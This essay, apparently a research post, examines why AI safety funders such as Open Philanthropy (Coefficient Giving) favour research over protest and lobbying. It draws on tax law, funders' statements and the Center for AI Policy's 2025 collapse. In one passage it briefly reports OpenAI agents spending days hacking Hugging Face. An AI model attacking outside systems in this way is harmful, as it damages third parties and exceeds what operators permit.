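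Donor-advised funds can also support foreign groups. According to the Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds*, the fund's sponsor must either determine in good faith that the group is equivalent to an American charity or monitor how it spends the grant. This could matter for PauseAI, whose legal entity is a Dutch foundation. The foundation has held ANBI status, the Dutch tax status for charities, since February 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, so its Dutch donors can deduct their gifts. Its 2026 policy plan lists organising protests among its activities, so a group in the Netherlands can campaign for a pause and hold protests while remaining a tax-deductible charity.

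### Lawful protest and civil disobedience

American law treats protest differently once the organisers plan to break the law. The main authority is the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 75-384* (1975), which concerned an antiwar group that mostly sponsored demonstrations at military sites, federal agencies and defence companies. The group urged demonstrators to block traffic, disrupt government work and stop the movement of supplies. The IRS refused it tax exemption under both 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4), reasoning that a charity can't have an illegal purpose and that deliberate law-breaking is contrary to the general welfare. A group can therefore avoid the limits on charities' lobbying by becoming a 501(c)(4), but not the restriction on planned law-breaking. That restriction also constrains American funders of disruptive climate protest, such as the Climate Emergency Fund.

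The group also held peace marches, but the IRS based its refusal on the illegal acts the group planned, so the ruling doesn't ban protest itself. The IRS distinguished those acts from an "isolated or inadvertent violation" of a regulation, so a charity would be in a much stronger position if a marcher ignored its instructions and got arrested than if it had planned the arrest.

The law is less clear about charities that do mostly lawful work but sponsor a little civil disobedience. According to ICNL's *Evolving Threats to the Tax-Exempt Status of 501(c)(3) Nonprofits*, the test is whether the charity's purpose is illegal or its illegal activity is substantial. The IRS cited its 1975 ruling when it revoked a charity's exemption in *Determination Letter 201924018* (2019), but that case also involved excessive lobbying and false statements in the charity's application, so it doesn't show how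 much law-breaking would have been enough by itself. A cautious funder would probably avoid any group that plans to break the law. Most AI groups avoid civil disobedience anyway, so this legal risk can't explain their small budgets.

Funders may also fear investigation over lawful protests. *The IRS has launched at least 4 criminal probes into left-wing groups* (Walker, 2026) describes an internal memo, obtained by The New York Times, showing that the IRS had reviewed organisations the administration believed were funding demonstrations outside an immigration jail in Newark. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), senators cited the 1975 ruling and accepted that unlawful activity can endanger an exemption, but objected to reported plans to choose targets by their politics. The Treasury is also preparing new reporting rules for fiscal sponsorship. Nonprofit leaders told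 Bloomberg Government that the rules could discourage such arrangements (*Nonprofits Fear Drop in Charity Work After New Trump Policy*, 2026).

A funder could reasonably worry about that in late 2026. But the worry can't explain much of the existing imbalance, because the presidential directives behind the investigations date from September 2025, and AI safety funders had by then favoured research for a decade.

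### How much of the tilt the law explains

Suppose an American charity spent $200,000 a year campaigning for an AI pause, slightly more than PauseAI has averaged. It could spend up to $40,000 on lobbying, including up to $10,000 on asking the public to contact legislators about a bill. The other $160,000 could pay for lawful rallies, public meetings, films, local organisers and campaigns against AI companies. A private foundation could cover the whole budget with a general support grant if it earmarked none of the money for lobbying. Tax law is therefore a poor explanation for why groups of this size get almost no large grants.

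Charity law explains more about large-scale grassroots lobbying. A charity that spends $10 million a year would reach its grassroots limit after spending $162,500 on getting voters to phone Congress about a bill. If it wanted to spend most of its budget on that campaign, it would need a 501(c)(4) and donors willing to give up the tax deduction. A think tank of the same size could legally spend nearly all its money on studies of the same bill.

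The law probably has an indirect effect too, since legal advice and budget checks take time, and a charity's managers may prefer to stay well inside the limits. The Long-Term Future Fund's difficulty with grants close to policy work may be an example. But tax law doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to funding outside work, because lawful protests against AI companies use none of the lobbying allowance and have still received very little money.

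## Open Philanthropy's reasons for favouring research and expert policy work

Charity law leaves so much room for public campaigns that funders' preference for research probably owes more to their own judgement than to the law. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explained Open Philanthropy's judgement around the end of 2020, more than two years before the first pause groups formed. It opens with an example from nuclear policy. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force that wrote a report on the control of Soviet nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for the report's authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. One of the authors then helped draft a bill, and by 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

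This was inside work at every stage. Open Philanthropy presented it only as an example of what technology policy can achieve, and said it wasn't suggesting that AI risks resemble loose nuclear weapons. The politics also differ, because no industry had much to lose from securing Soviet warheads, whereas AI companies could lose a lot from strict regulation. A good briefing might therefore not be enough.

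### Sign uncertainty

On AI, Open Philanthropy often didn't know what to ask politicians for. It wanted "intermediate goals" that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI, its term for AI with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. But it often couldn't tell whether achieving a goal would do good or harm, a problem it called "sign uncertainty". Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might ease political conflict through economic growth, but it might also leave too little time to solve safety problems.

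A footnote gives the example of a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. A riskier grant of the same size has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected benefit is (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000. The riskier grant is twice as likely to help as to harm, but its expected benefit per dollar is half that of the first. Open Philanthropy only funds work whose expected benefit per dollar is above a certain level, so it may turn down a grant that it expects to do good on balance.

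Open Philanthropy therefore favoured research into which goals were worth pursuing, training for people entering the field, and expert advice for governments and companies. It also funded some advocacy where it had become confident about the goal, such as raising awareness of how hard it is to be sure an advanced AI system is safe. The post lists 37 grants since 2015 that were at least partly for AI governance. Most went to think tanks, universities and similar institutions. Among the recipients, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group with paying members, was probably the closest to a mass-membership campaign.

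### Does the argument favour experts over campaigners?

The cost-benefit analysis is sound, but Open Philanthropy was uncertain about which goals to pursue, and experts and protesters can pursue the same goal. If tighter regulation would push AI development into less careful countries, it would do the same harm whether a think tank or a protest march brought it about. A funder who prefers the think tank needs another reason to expect public campaigns to go wrong more often.

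There are plausible reasons to favour research and expert policy work over campaigning. An expert can quietly drop a mistaken recommendation, but a movement that has recruited thousands of people around a slogan can't easily change it. A demand that sounds absurd to officials can also make more modest proposals look unreasonable. The 2020 post makes neither argument, and both would need evidence. tlevin, a forum user who helped to allocate Open Philanthropy's governance money but was posting in a personal capacity, argued that anyone who cites regulations that backfired as a reason not to regulate AI has to show that AI policy is likely to backfire too. The same standard should apply to campaigns, since a few famous failures don't show that the average campaign does harm.

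The answer also depends on how valuable success would be. In Open Philanthropy's example, the risky grant would match the safe one if success were worth 150 units instead of 100, because (0.4 × 150) − 20 = 40. Someone who thinks that only public pressure can win strong regulation could still prefer the campaign despite a 20% chance of harm.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged some uncertainty about whether its technical alignment grants did more good than harm, though it had also met this problem, and more often, in governance. One of its 37 listed grants went to OpenAI in 2017. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* wrote in 2026 that this grant looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". Its net effect is hard to establish, because OpenAI might have grown just as fast without the money. But a donor worried about speeding up AI development had an obvious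 reason to question whether a grant to an AI developer would do more good than harm.

The best case for research is that it can reduce the uncertainty. If a study could identify in advance when the risky grant would do harm, the funder would hold back in those cases, and the expected benefit would rise from 20 units to 40. The study would have to be correct and finished before the funder decides. The case for more study also weakens as funders reach conclusions. For example, tighter regulation was the post's first example of sign uncertainty, but by November 2024 the head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team had written that AI companies needed substantial regulatory guardrails.

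### What Muehlhauser said about grants and refusals

That team leader was Luke Muehlhauser, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog. On 14 November 2024, in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), he set out to correct misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy funded. He wrote that most of its AI safety money had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, and less to advocacy for specific interventions. The reason he gave was uncertainty about how large the risk is, which dangers are most worrying, when they might arrive and what would reduce them.

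Muehlhauser added that Open Philanthropy's AI teams spent almost no time advocating for particular policies themselves. They funded many organisations that developed and argued for policies, some of which wanted nearly opposite things. This makes sense if the debate improves the policies, since otherwise the grants would partly cancel out. But the same reasoning supports funding at least some people who campaign for a pause. A funder willing to support grantees who contradict one another can't object to pause campaigners merely because it disagrees with them.

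He also warned against inferring much from a refusal. Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of opportunities, and he thought most guesses about its reasons were wrong. Staff often considered a project good but had other priorities that quarter, or thought another funder would suit it better. For example, some policy groups outside the United States should have local funders, and some organisations may prefer donors without ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other philanthropists, and in the previous year it had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures towards work on global catastrophic risks.

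How much this helps a rejected group depends on how much those other donors give. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, especially for his own team, and Habryka offered to bet that the share was above 90% once they excluded gifts that donors would have made anyway. Without that exclusion, Good Ventures' share was about four-fifths in 2025, after Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from other donors. That is well below Habryka's figure, although he was counting differently and for an earlier year. Muehlhauser also acknowledged that these other funders turn down most of the recommendations they receive. A group that Good Ventures won't support can therefore seek funding elsewhere, but much less money is available there.

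### Public argument and work behind the scenes

On 3 December 2024 Muehlhauser said, giving his personal view, that he wanted people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone to make their case "loudly and repeatedly", because lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he thought public argument would have limited effect while the evidence was unclear, AI had automated little of the economy and its failures had caused few deaths. He credited most concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included the international network of AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, companies' own safety policies, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

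A list of finished policies will tend to favour insiders, because it is easier to identify who drafted a policy than who created the public concern that made it possible. Muehlhauser partly allowed for this by noting that earlier writing about AI risk had influenced many of the people involved. He called public argument possibly necessary but "far from sufficient". That is a good reason to fund insiders, but it doesn't settle how a donor should divide the next million dollars between insiders and campaigners.

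Habryka's best guess, which he stressed was not a confident one, was that the efforts in these examples had done more harm than good overall. He thought that the export controls were feeding an arms race between the United States and China, and that companies' safety policies had delayed regulation that didn't depend on the companies. He suspected that secrecy was part of the problem, because people working in private often couldn't be honest about their motives. Neither he nor Muehlhauser offered a measurement of the net effect. But if informed people can disagree about whether expert policy work does more good than harm, the same uncertainty about protest can't be a special objection to it.

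Some of the limits that Muehlhauser saw in 2024 have since weakened. His 2026 post on the shortage of grantmakers begins with an Anthropic model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Coefficient Giving has mentioned that OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If weak evidence was making public argument less effective, such events should help.

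Muehlhauser also wrote in his November statement that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that people criticised them too rarely. He added that several of Open Philanthropy's grantees regularly criticised the companies in official communications, and that organisations it had directed money to were proposing policies that almost all of the companies opposed. Some readers were sceptical, and on 3 January 2025 he posted a colleague's list of 32 examples of criticism by staff and grantees.

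After Habryka questioned some of the names, Muehlhauser acknowledged on 5 January that the list wrongly included two journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded. He kept a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy had previously funded. The corrected list is decent evidence that grantees felt free to criticise AI companies. It is weaker evidence about official communications, because 29 of the original 32 entries were links to posts on the social network X, mostly by individuals.

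### No published rule on protest

Neither the 2020 post nor Muehlhauser's statements set out a policy on protest or mass-membership groups. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance doesn't mention either in its lists of subjects, project types and selection criteria. Any claim that the organisation refuses to fund such groups is therefore an inference from its grants.

A restriction could exist without a published rule, however. In his statement of 14 November 2024, Muehlhauser stressed the need for policy work that engages conservatives but didn't mention that Good Ventures was unwilling to fund some of it. A reader noticed that he had named "several funders" for this work but not Good Ventures. Five days later he confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy "some time ago" that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. A similar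 unpublished preference could apply to protest, though nothing in his statements suggests that it does.

The call for proposals is better evidence of what staff were looking for. It was open when Muehlhauser wrote in November 2024 and closed on 25 January 2026. Its six subject areas were technical AI governance, policy development, the policies of AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Staff wanted people to develop ideas in these areas and check them carefully. For research, they preferred applicants who worked with an established institution, such as a think tank or academic laboratory.

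A campaign group could have applied under "other projects", but Coefficient Giving warned that proposals in that category were less likely to succeed by default. Its examples included conferences, a database of AI incidents and a website that tracks companies' safety commitments. It discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims and set a higher standard for unrestricted support, which usually went to groups with a proven record. A local organising network would have had trouble on all these points.

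PauseAI may also have been too small to get a grant. Coefficient typically preferred to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year and to leave smaller projects to other funders, though it would consider those projects if the other funders had said no. PauseAI's average budget is below that range. PauseAI US's projected 2026 budget of $440,000 is within it, so size can't explain why that group didn't get a grant.

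Coefficient also didn't plan to give feedback on most initial applications. This saves staff time, but it weakens Muehlhauser's complaint about wrong guesses. If a funder gives no reason for a refusal, applicants will guess, and those who already distrust the funder will probably assume the worst.

### A shortage of applicants or a lack of welcome?

In response to the complaint about right-of-centre groups, Muehlhauser wrote that his team had searched for years and found only a few opportunities above its bar, although millions of dollars were available. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy's own earlier choices kept it from meeting most of the people who could do such work. Both could be right, because people who expect to be refused tend not to apply.

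Like advocacy, technical safety work faced shortages. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, reported that a lack of grantmakers had held back funding and that staff had been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for money. The organisation then set up a new team for technical grants and planned an open call for applications, but no comparable call for organisers of public campaigns followed.

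Some grassroots advocates could have applied for funding. Elmore discussed a pause with Open Philanthropy in 2023. By 25 November 2026, Gates (2026) had assembled a long roundup of grassroots groups in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, and called them very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates isn't a neutral judge, having founded one of these groups, and the groups wrote most of their own descriptions. The roundup shows that there are potential applicants, but not whether they would meet Coefficient's bar. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts that bar at a "social return" of at least 2,000 times the money spent, so a group could easily do some good and still fall short.

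A poor record can also result partly from poor funding. Elmore complains that people in effective altruism stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss them. Coefficient's emphasis on track record creates a similar difficulty for any new kind of work. Coefficient has overcome this elsewhere by recruiting founders and paying them to start.

In late 2025, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* announced a plan to "dramatically scale up" what Coefficient calls active grantmaking, in which staff identify a gap, design a project to fill it and persuade a suitable person to run it. The gaps included some professional advocacy, such as policy work in neglected countries and projects to promote better model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI model should behave. The list didn't include constituent organising or protest.

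Muehlhauser later explained that closing the governance call had freed staff for this search. In May 2026 he wanted a credible scorecard of AI companies, which could support public pressure on them, and he named "strategic communications" among the areas where new staff might develop a strategy. In September Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives. These steps suggest a broader approach, at least towards communication, but they don't commit Coefficient to funding mass campaigns.

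Active grantmaking also makes a funder's grants better evidence of its priorities. When a funder only responds to applications, it may fund none of a certain kind of work because nobody good applied. When it decides which organisations should exist and then looks for people to run them, the gaps depend much more on its own priorities. If Coefficient works this way for a few years and its new projects include no membership groups, a shortage of applicants will be a weak explanation.

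### Too few grantmakers

In 2026, Coefficient most often cited a lack of staff as its reason for leaving good work unfunded. The blogger Scott Alexander challenged this in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes millions using temporary evaluators who work for a month or two. He asked why Coefficient couldn't copy this method if it works.

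Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a group that Coefficient thinks well of might still need money. The group might want a wider range of donors, its next project might fall below Coefficient's bar for funding, or staff might not have reviewed its latest plans yet. These reasons fit existing grantees better than a pause group that Coefficient has never funded. More likely, staff rate such a group's work below the bar, expect it to do harm, or haven't looked at it closely.

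Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, and doubted that grantmakers were in short supply. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that this ratio was the wrong comparison, because much of the job is bringing new people into the field. That is a fair answer, but it makes the staff shortage a weaker explanation for the balance of tactics. Founding an organisation takes far more staff time than assessing an application, and Coefficient has chosen to use its scarce time to found certain kinds of organisation when it could have chosen campaign groups.

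Grant approval has also become quicker. Coefficient Giving reported in 2026 that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Requiring fewer sign-offs could help divisive applicants, since fewer people inside Coefficient can block them, though Good Ventures can still refuse.

### Elmore's charge

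Holly Elmore doesn't believe the stated reasons. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, written around the end of 2025, she recalls that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" for refusing to explore a pause as a policy or an advocacy cause. She says it lied to her "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She had been vaguer in 2024, when she wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election* that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund the group "for political reasons".

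Elmore took part in the 2023 exchange, so her account is good evidence that Open Philanthropy turned the idea down. It is much weaker evidence of the motive, because she doesn't describe the reasons she heard or explain how she learned of the hidden one she alleges. Her suspicion has some basis, since the founders of Good Ventures have invested in Anthropic. But Open Philanthropy published its sign-uncertainty argument before Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it can't have invented it to protect the company. Staff could still have applied the argument more strictly to a campaign that threatened Anthropic than to a think tank. Muehlhauser's support for regulation that AI companies oppose is evidence against her charge, but it doesn't show what others at the organisation wanted in 2023.

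One commenter on Elmore's post suggested a more ordinary explanation, which was that people disagree about how well a pause movement would work, how the public would receive it, how much safety work is possible inside AI companies and how likely a catastrophe is. Elmore replied that the disagreement was more fundamental, and that most objections to a pause stemmed from fear of losing reputation with the industry and access to it.

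This is easier to believe than her claim about Anthropic. A funder could value good relations with AI companies because it thinks safety research depends on them, without caring whether any company makes money. Muehlhauser's list of achievements included the companies' own safety policies, which outsiders can influence only if the companies will talk to them. The messages from 2023 would help to show which motive mattered. So would Open Philanthropy's response to campaigns aimed only at Anthropic's competitors. A funder protecting its access to the whole industry would refuse to fund those campaigns, but one protecting Anthropic would have less reason to refuse.

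## The closure of the Center for AI Policy

Elmore wanted money for a pause campaign, so her experience can't show whether funders disliked protest, the idea of a pause or advocacy in general. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) is a better test of how far their reluctance went, because it lobbied Congress for safety rules without campaigning for a pause or staging protests. It still closed in 2025 after the main AI safety funders turned it down.

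### Two years of lobbying

CAIP launched in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Much of that team left soon after the first professionals arrived in the winter. Green-Lowe, whom CAIP had hired to write legislation, then also had to run the organisation, recruit staff and raise money. The team did not reach its full size of ten until January 2025. As a 501(c)(4) organisation, CAIP could lobby without a spending limit and endorse candidates.

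CAIP's main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, published in April 2024. It would have required developers of the most advanced AI systems to undergo private audits, and allowed a small government office to block a release if it found an audit unsatisfactory. The bill also covered liability for disasters, monitoring of large data centres and emergency powers. Green-Lowe said that congressional staff reacted to talk of a pause with blank stares, but invited CAIP back to discuss audits.

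By May 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, none of which passed. It had endorsed about a dozen other bills, and was the only listed endorser of one that would have paid for customer checks at companies selling synthetic DNA. These figures come from a fundraising appeal, and Green-Lowe said Washington norms kept him from naming the three offices, so outsiders can't check the edits. A former staff member who wrote a post-mortem was more cautious, and said nobody really knew what impact CAIP had had.

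Most of this was professional advocacy. CAIP had only begun to organise constituents. In February 2025 it brought 14 university groups to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks, and it planned to bring hundreds of volunteers that autumn.

### The refusals

CAIP raised money easily in 2024. Green-Lowe estimated that finding a new employee took about 80 hours of work, while raising that person's salary for a year took about one hour. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. It needed about $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left in May. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the donor Macroscopic Ventures had all declined to fund it, as had several smaller or individual funders. CAIP also tried crowdfunding, with two appeals listed on its Manifund profile. By June it could no longer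 pay anyone, and it stopped operating.

Open Philanthropy's rejection email, which Green-Lowe later published, is the best evidence of why a funder turned CAIP down. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but concluded that the group's added impact didn't clear an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) advocacy organisations. It said donors had little money for such groups because of "heightened sensitivities" and worse tax treatment. It also doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record too weak, though better than it had first thought.

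Open Philanthropy's reluctance extended beyond street tactics, because it openly held lobbying groups to a stricter standard. The tax disadvantage is real, but the email also noted that an ordinary charity could do what CAIP was good at, such as developing policy and educating officials. CAIP was trying to set up a charitable partner, and a private donor had pledged money for it, but IRS delays held up the gift.

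The other funders gave different reasons, or none. Longview told CAIP that it was doing good work but that there were more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, thought political advocacy as a whole was unpromising. Another worried that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that kills everyone, and that it would give up honesty to gain influence. The second manager's objection is almost the opposite of a fear of radicalism, and it probably would not have applied to a group like PauseAI.

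In May 2025 Green-Lowe complained that no funder had been able to share a specific criticism. This was a little unfair to Open Philanthropy, which had criticised CAIP's political skill and lobbying record in an email. But the email gave no examples and didn't say what record would be good enough.

Some readers of Green-Lowe's appeal took the refusals as a warning. One commenter argued that when every major funder has passed on an organisation, there is usually a reason, and that funders have strong incentives not to publish it. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* disputes the general point, reporting from its author's personal grantmaking that the projects major funders pass up are often not duds. The refusals were also not fully independent. Some funders told Green-Lowe that they had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't worth funding, and a recommender for the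 Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". If several funders asked the same few people in Washington, the refusals could reflect only a few judgements.

### Trouble inside the group

The former staff member began the post-mortem believing that funders broadly opposed advocacy. People familiar with the funding world disagreed, and the staff member came to think that CAIP's own mistakes had mattered more. The worst was probably hiring too fast, which put people in jobs that didn't suit them and left gaps in technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the group's mission, and two members of the founding team left early.

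Co-founder Thomas Larsen was among those who left CAIP, departing in spring 2024. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than expected, doubted that CAIP could achieve enough before superintelligence arrived, and wanted to do research and forecasting instead. A commenter suggested that donors had trusted Larsen personally and lost interest when he left. Green-Lowe agreed that this was among the most important parts of the story, but he thought funders had given far too much weight to one person's change of mind.

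This explanation fits the timing better than a general bias against advocacy. CAIP was a lobbying group both in 2024, when donors were generous, and in 2025, so something else must have changed, and its reputation evidently did. A general bias better explains the decisions of funders that had never been keen, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which sent CAIP a form rejection in March 2024.

The post-mortem still concluded that funders held advocacy groups to too high a standard. Funders worried that a weak group would use up the limited time policymakers have for AI safety, and that clumsy lobbying could make the issue partisan or lock in bad rules. The author found the first worry less convincing than the second, because a legislator who attends one event on AI risk may become more willing to attend the next. Funders wanted outstanding leaders with long experience of AI safety or Congress.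 Few people have that experience, and it is hard to get without first working for an advocacy group.

### The advocates who did get money

Funders had not rejected lobbying outright, since they gave money to comparable groups. Around the time CAIP closed, Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute had both funded Encode, a youth-led advocacy group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also supported the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety and, in earlier rounds, CAIP itself.

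Americans for Responsible Innovation is the most useful comparison because Open Philanthropy backed it but refused CAIP. It worked on present harms as well as catastrophic ones, and Green-Lowe described it as more focused on moderate bills, such as funding for voluntary federal standards. CAIP spoke openly about catastrophe and wanted binding rules for every American developer of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy may therefore have preferred the more moderate message. But Americans for Responsible Innovation also had the largest team in the field and a lot of conventional policy experience, so Open Philanthropy may have thought it was better at lobbying. Because the groups differed in both message and lobbying resources, comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

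Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have put legal safety duties on AI developers, so its funders were evidently willing to support a group that wanted binding rules. This is some evidence that not every funder required moderation. CAIP's closure therefore supports a narrower claim than Green-Lowe's, which is that at least one dominant funder made it harder for lobbying groups to get money, and a group with a troubled start couldn't meet the standard. Showing a bias against advocacy would also require knowing how the same funder treated research groups that had lost a founder and hired badly.

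### Who decides on the grants

*An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe's seven-post series that began with his appeal, blames the funders' staff and procedures. He used LinkedIn profiles and official biographies to classify people who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He counted people as experts in political advocacy only if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including some experience persuading others to take a political position.

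Only one person clearly qualified as a political expert. Green-Lowe counted five close calls as half an expert each and ten people with minor political experience as 15% of an expert each, for a total of 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5 experts. He counted 15 people with mainly academic-style backgrounds as full researchers, and counted the five close calls and three of the people with minor political experience as half a researcher each. That gives 15 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 19 researchers, or 3.8 for every political expert.

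The result depends heavily on the five close calls, some of which were jobs that Longview hadn't yet filled. Researchers outnumber political experts by 2.2 to 1 if all five are counted as political experts, and by 8.6 to 1 if all five are counted as researchers. The census leaves out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders and the outside advisers whom funders consult. Green-Lowe thought many of those advisers were too junior, and that grantmakers could ignore them without consequence.

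Green-Lowe noticed that the ratio was close to the one he had found between researchers and advocates in the field, and inferred that grantmakers fund the kind of work they understand. That is plausible, but a funder that had decided on strategic grounds to support research would also hire researchers to choose the grants, so the two ratios would match without any bias. His explanation would look stronger if funders increased their support for advocacy after hiring political or policy experts, without changing their stated strategy. Open Philanthropy hired a political expert in April 2025, shortly after it rejected CAIP, and Longview was recruiting an AI policy specialist that June.

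He also found almost nobody who had made grants at a foundation outside effective altruism, the movement most of these funders came from. He argued that this lack of outside experience matters more in AI governance than in global health, because grantmakers in AI governance learn so little from results. Staff on a malaria programme can see whether cases fall, while a paper on AI policy might be widely cited without affecting the risk of catastrophe. Green-Lowe later clarified that funders could still measure intermediate results, such as edits to bills, but only with deliberate effort.

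He sent drafts of his criticisms to the five funders a week before publishing, and several of them corrected factual errors. One grant manager warned that public complaints could make it harder to recruit people with political experience. In the comments, a grantmaker replied that few competent people want to do the job full-time, and that part-timers take just as long to vet. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* showed that Coefficient Giving was still short of grantmakers a year later, a shortage that leaves little time for explaining refusals.

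However, Apart Research, an AI safety research group, also complained of poor feedback, saying that Open Philanthropy had engaged too little with its grants and given it no chance to answer doubts. Vague procedures may lead to bad decisions, but they don't explain why those decisions would favor research.

### How a scoring rubric works

Green-Lowe's remedy was a scoring rubric, a list of criteria with a fixed number of points for each. He had spent five years at HomeBase, an organisation that ran yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. A rehousing project could earn up to 3 points for enrolling clients in health insurance, up to 8 for providing the apartments it had promised and up to 2 for raising clients' incomes. Better results earned more points. Where numbers weren't available, independent judges scored detailed descriptions of good work, and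 HomeBase averaged their scores. It then ranked the applicants and published the results.

Suppose one project enrols 60% of its clients in insurance, provides every promised apartment and gets half the points for income. It scores 1.8 + 8 + 1 = 10.8. A second project enrols everyone, provides 75% of its apartments and gets full points for income, so it scores 3 + 6 + 2 = 11 and wins. If the county raised the maximum for apartments from 8 points to 10, the first project would win by 12.8 to 12.5. The county has to decide how much apartments matter to use the rubric, and it can't get the right answer from the rubric itself.

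AI safety funders already had some of these elements. Open Philanthropy published criteria such as track record and cost-effectiveness, but assessed them "holistically" and didn't assign points. At the Long-Term Future Fund, managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold, most recently 2.9. The score had no components, so an applicant couldn't tell what would raise it. One of the fund's managers told Green-Lowe that no functional fund had formal criteria, a claim the homelessness grants contradict. The manager added that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles.

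Another grantmaker worried that applicants would try to maximize their scores, for example by holding hundreds of useless meetings with junior congressional staff. Green-Lowe replied that a rubric can also score the quality of meetings, and that funders should remain free to override the total score if they explain why in writing. This is a good answer for comparing two lobbying groups, but it helps less in choosing between a lobbying group and a laboratory, which have no outputs in common.

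Making that choice requires a shared unit. One Long-Term Future Fund manager suggested the "micro-doom", a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, so a project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would count as 100 micro-dooms. The manager later decided that such estimates were too difficult and funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. Green-Lowe responded that if funders can't estimate even the order of magnitude, they should stop choosing between individual projects and support every plausible one in the best category, which he believed was advocacy. But funders would need the same kind of estimate to choose the best category.

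A rubric alone therefore wouldn't favour advocacy. CAIP would score well if the rubric gave points for meetings and edits to bills, and badly if it gave them for citations or a low risk of political backlash. A funder that distrusts lobbying could choose weights that reflect that distrust. Applicants could at least see the weights and dispute them, as Green-Lowe did with the rubric published by Ability Central, a foundation. He thought it gave too many points for the identity of a group's leaders and too few for evidence of need.

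Written weights could also have limited the damage from Larsen's departure, since CAIP would have lost at most the points set aside for leadership. They would have helped even before CAIP hired anyone. Green-Lowe wrote that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected for their money, he might well have told them he couldn't deliver it and turned down the work.

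## Donors' fear of reputational damage after the collapse of FTX

Open Philanthropy cited donors' "heightened sensitivities" about lobbying groups as one reason for turning down the Center for AI Policy. Some of that caution may go back to November 2022, when FTX collapsed in a fraud scandal and AI safety lost one of its two very large donors. That left Good Ventures as the obvious donor to ask for money and to blame when something went wrong.

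### What the Future Fund left behind

The FTX Future Fund got most of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It launched in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI risk, and planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, counted 262 grants and investments worth $132 million by June 2022, using archived copies of the fund's website. Fortune (2022) put the total at $160 million by September.

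On 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's team resigned and warned that it probably couldn't honour its commitments. Korbinian Kettnaker had just begun a PhD at Cambridge, counting on a $158,000 grant that hadn't yet arrived. He couldn't find other funding and left in February.

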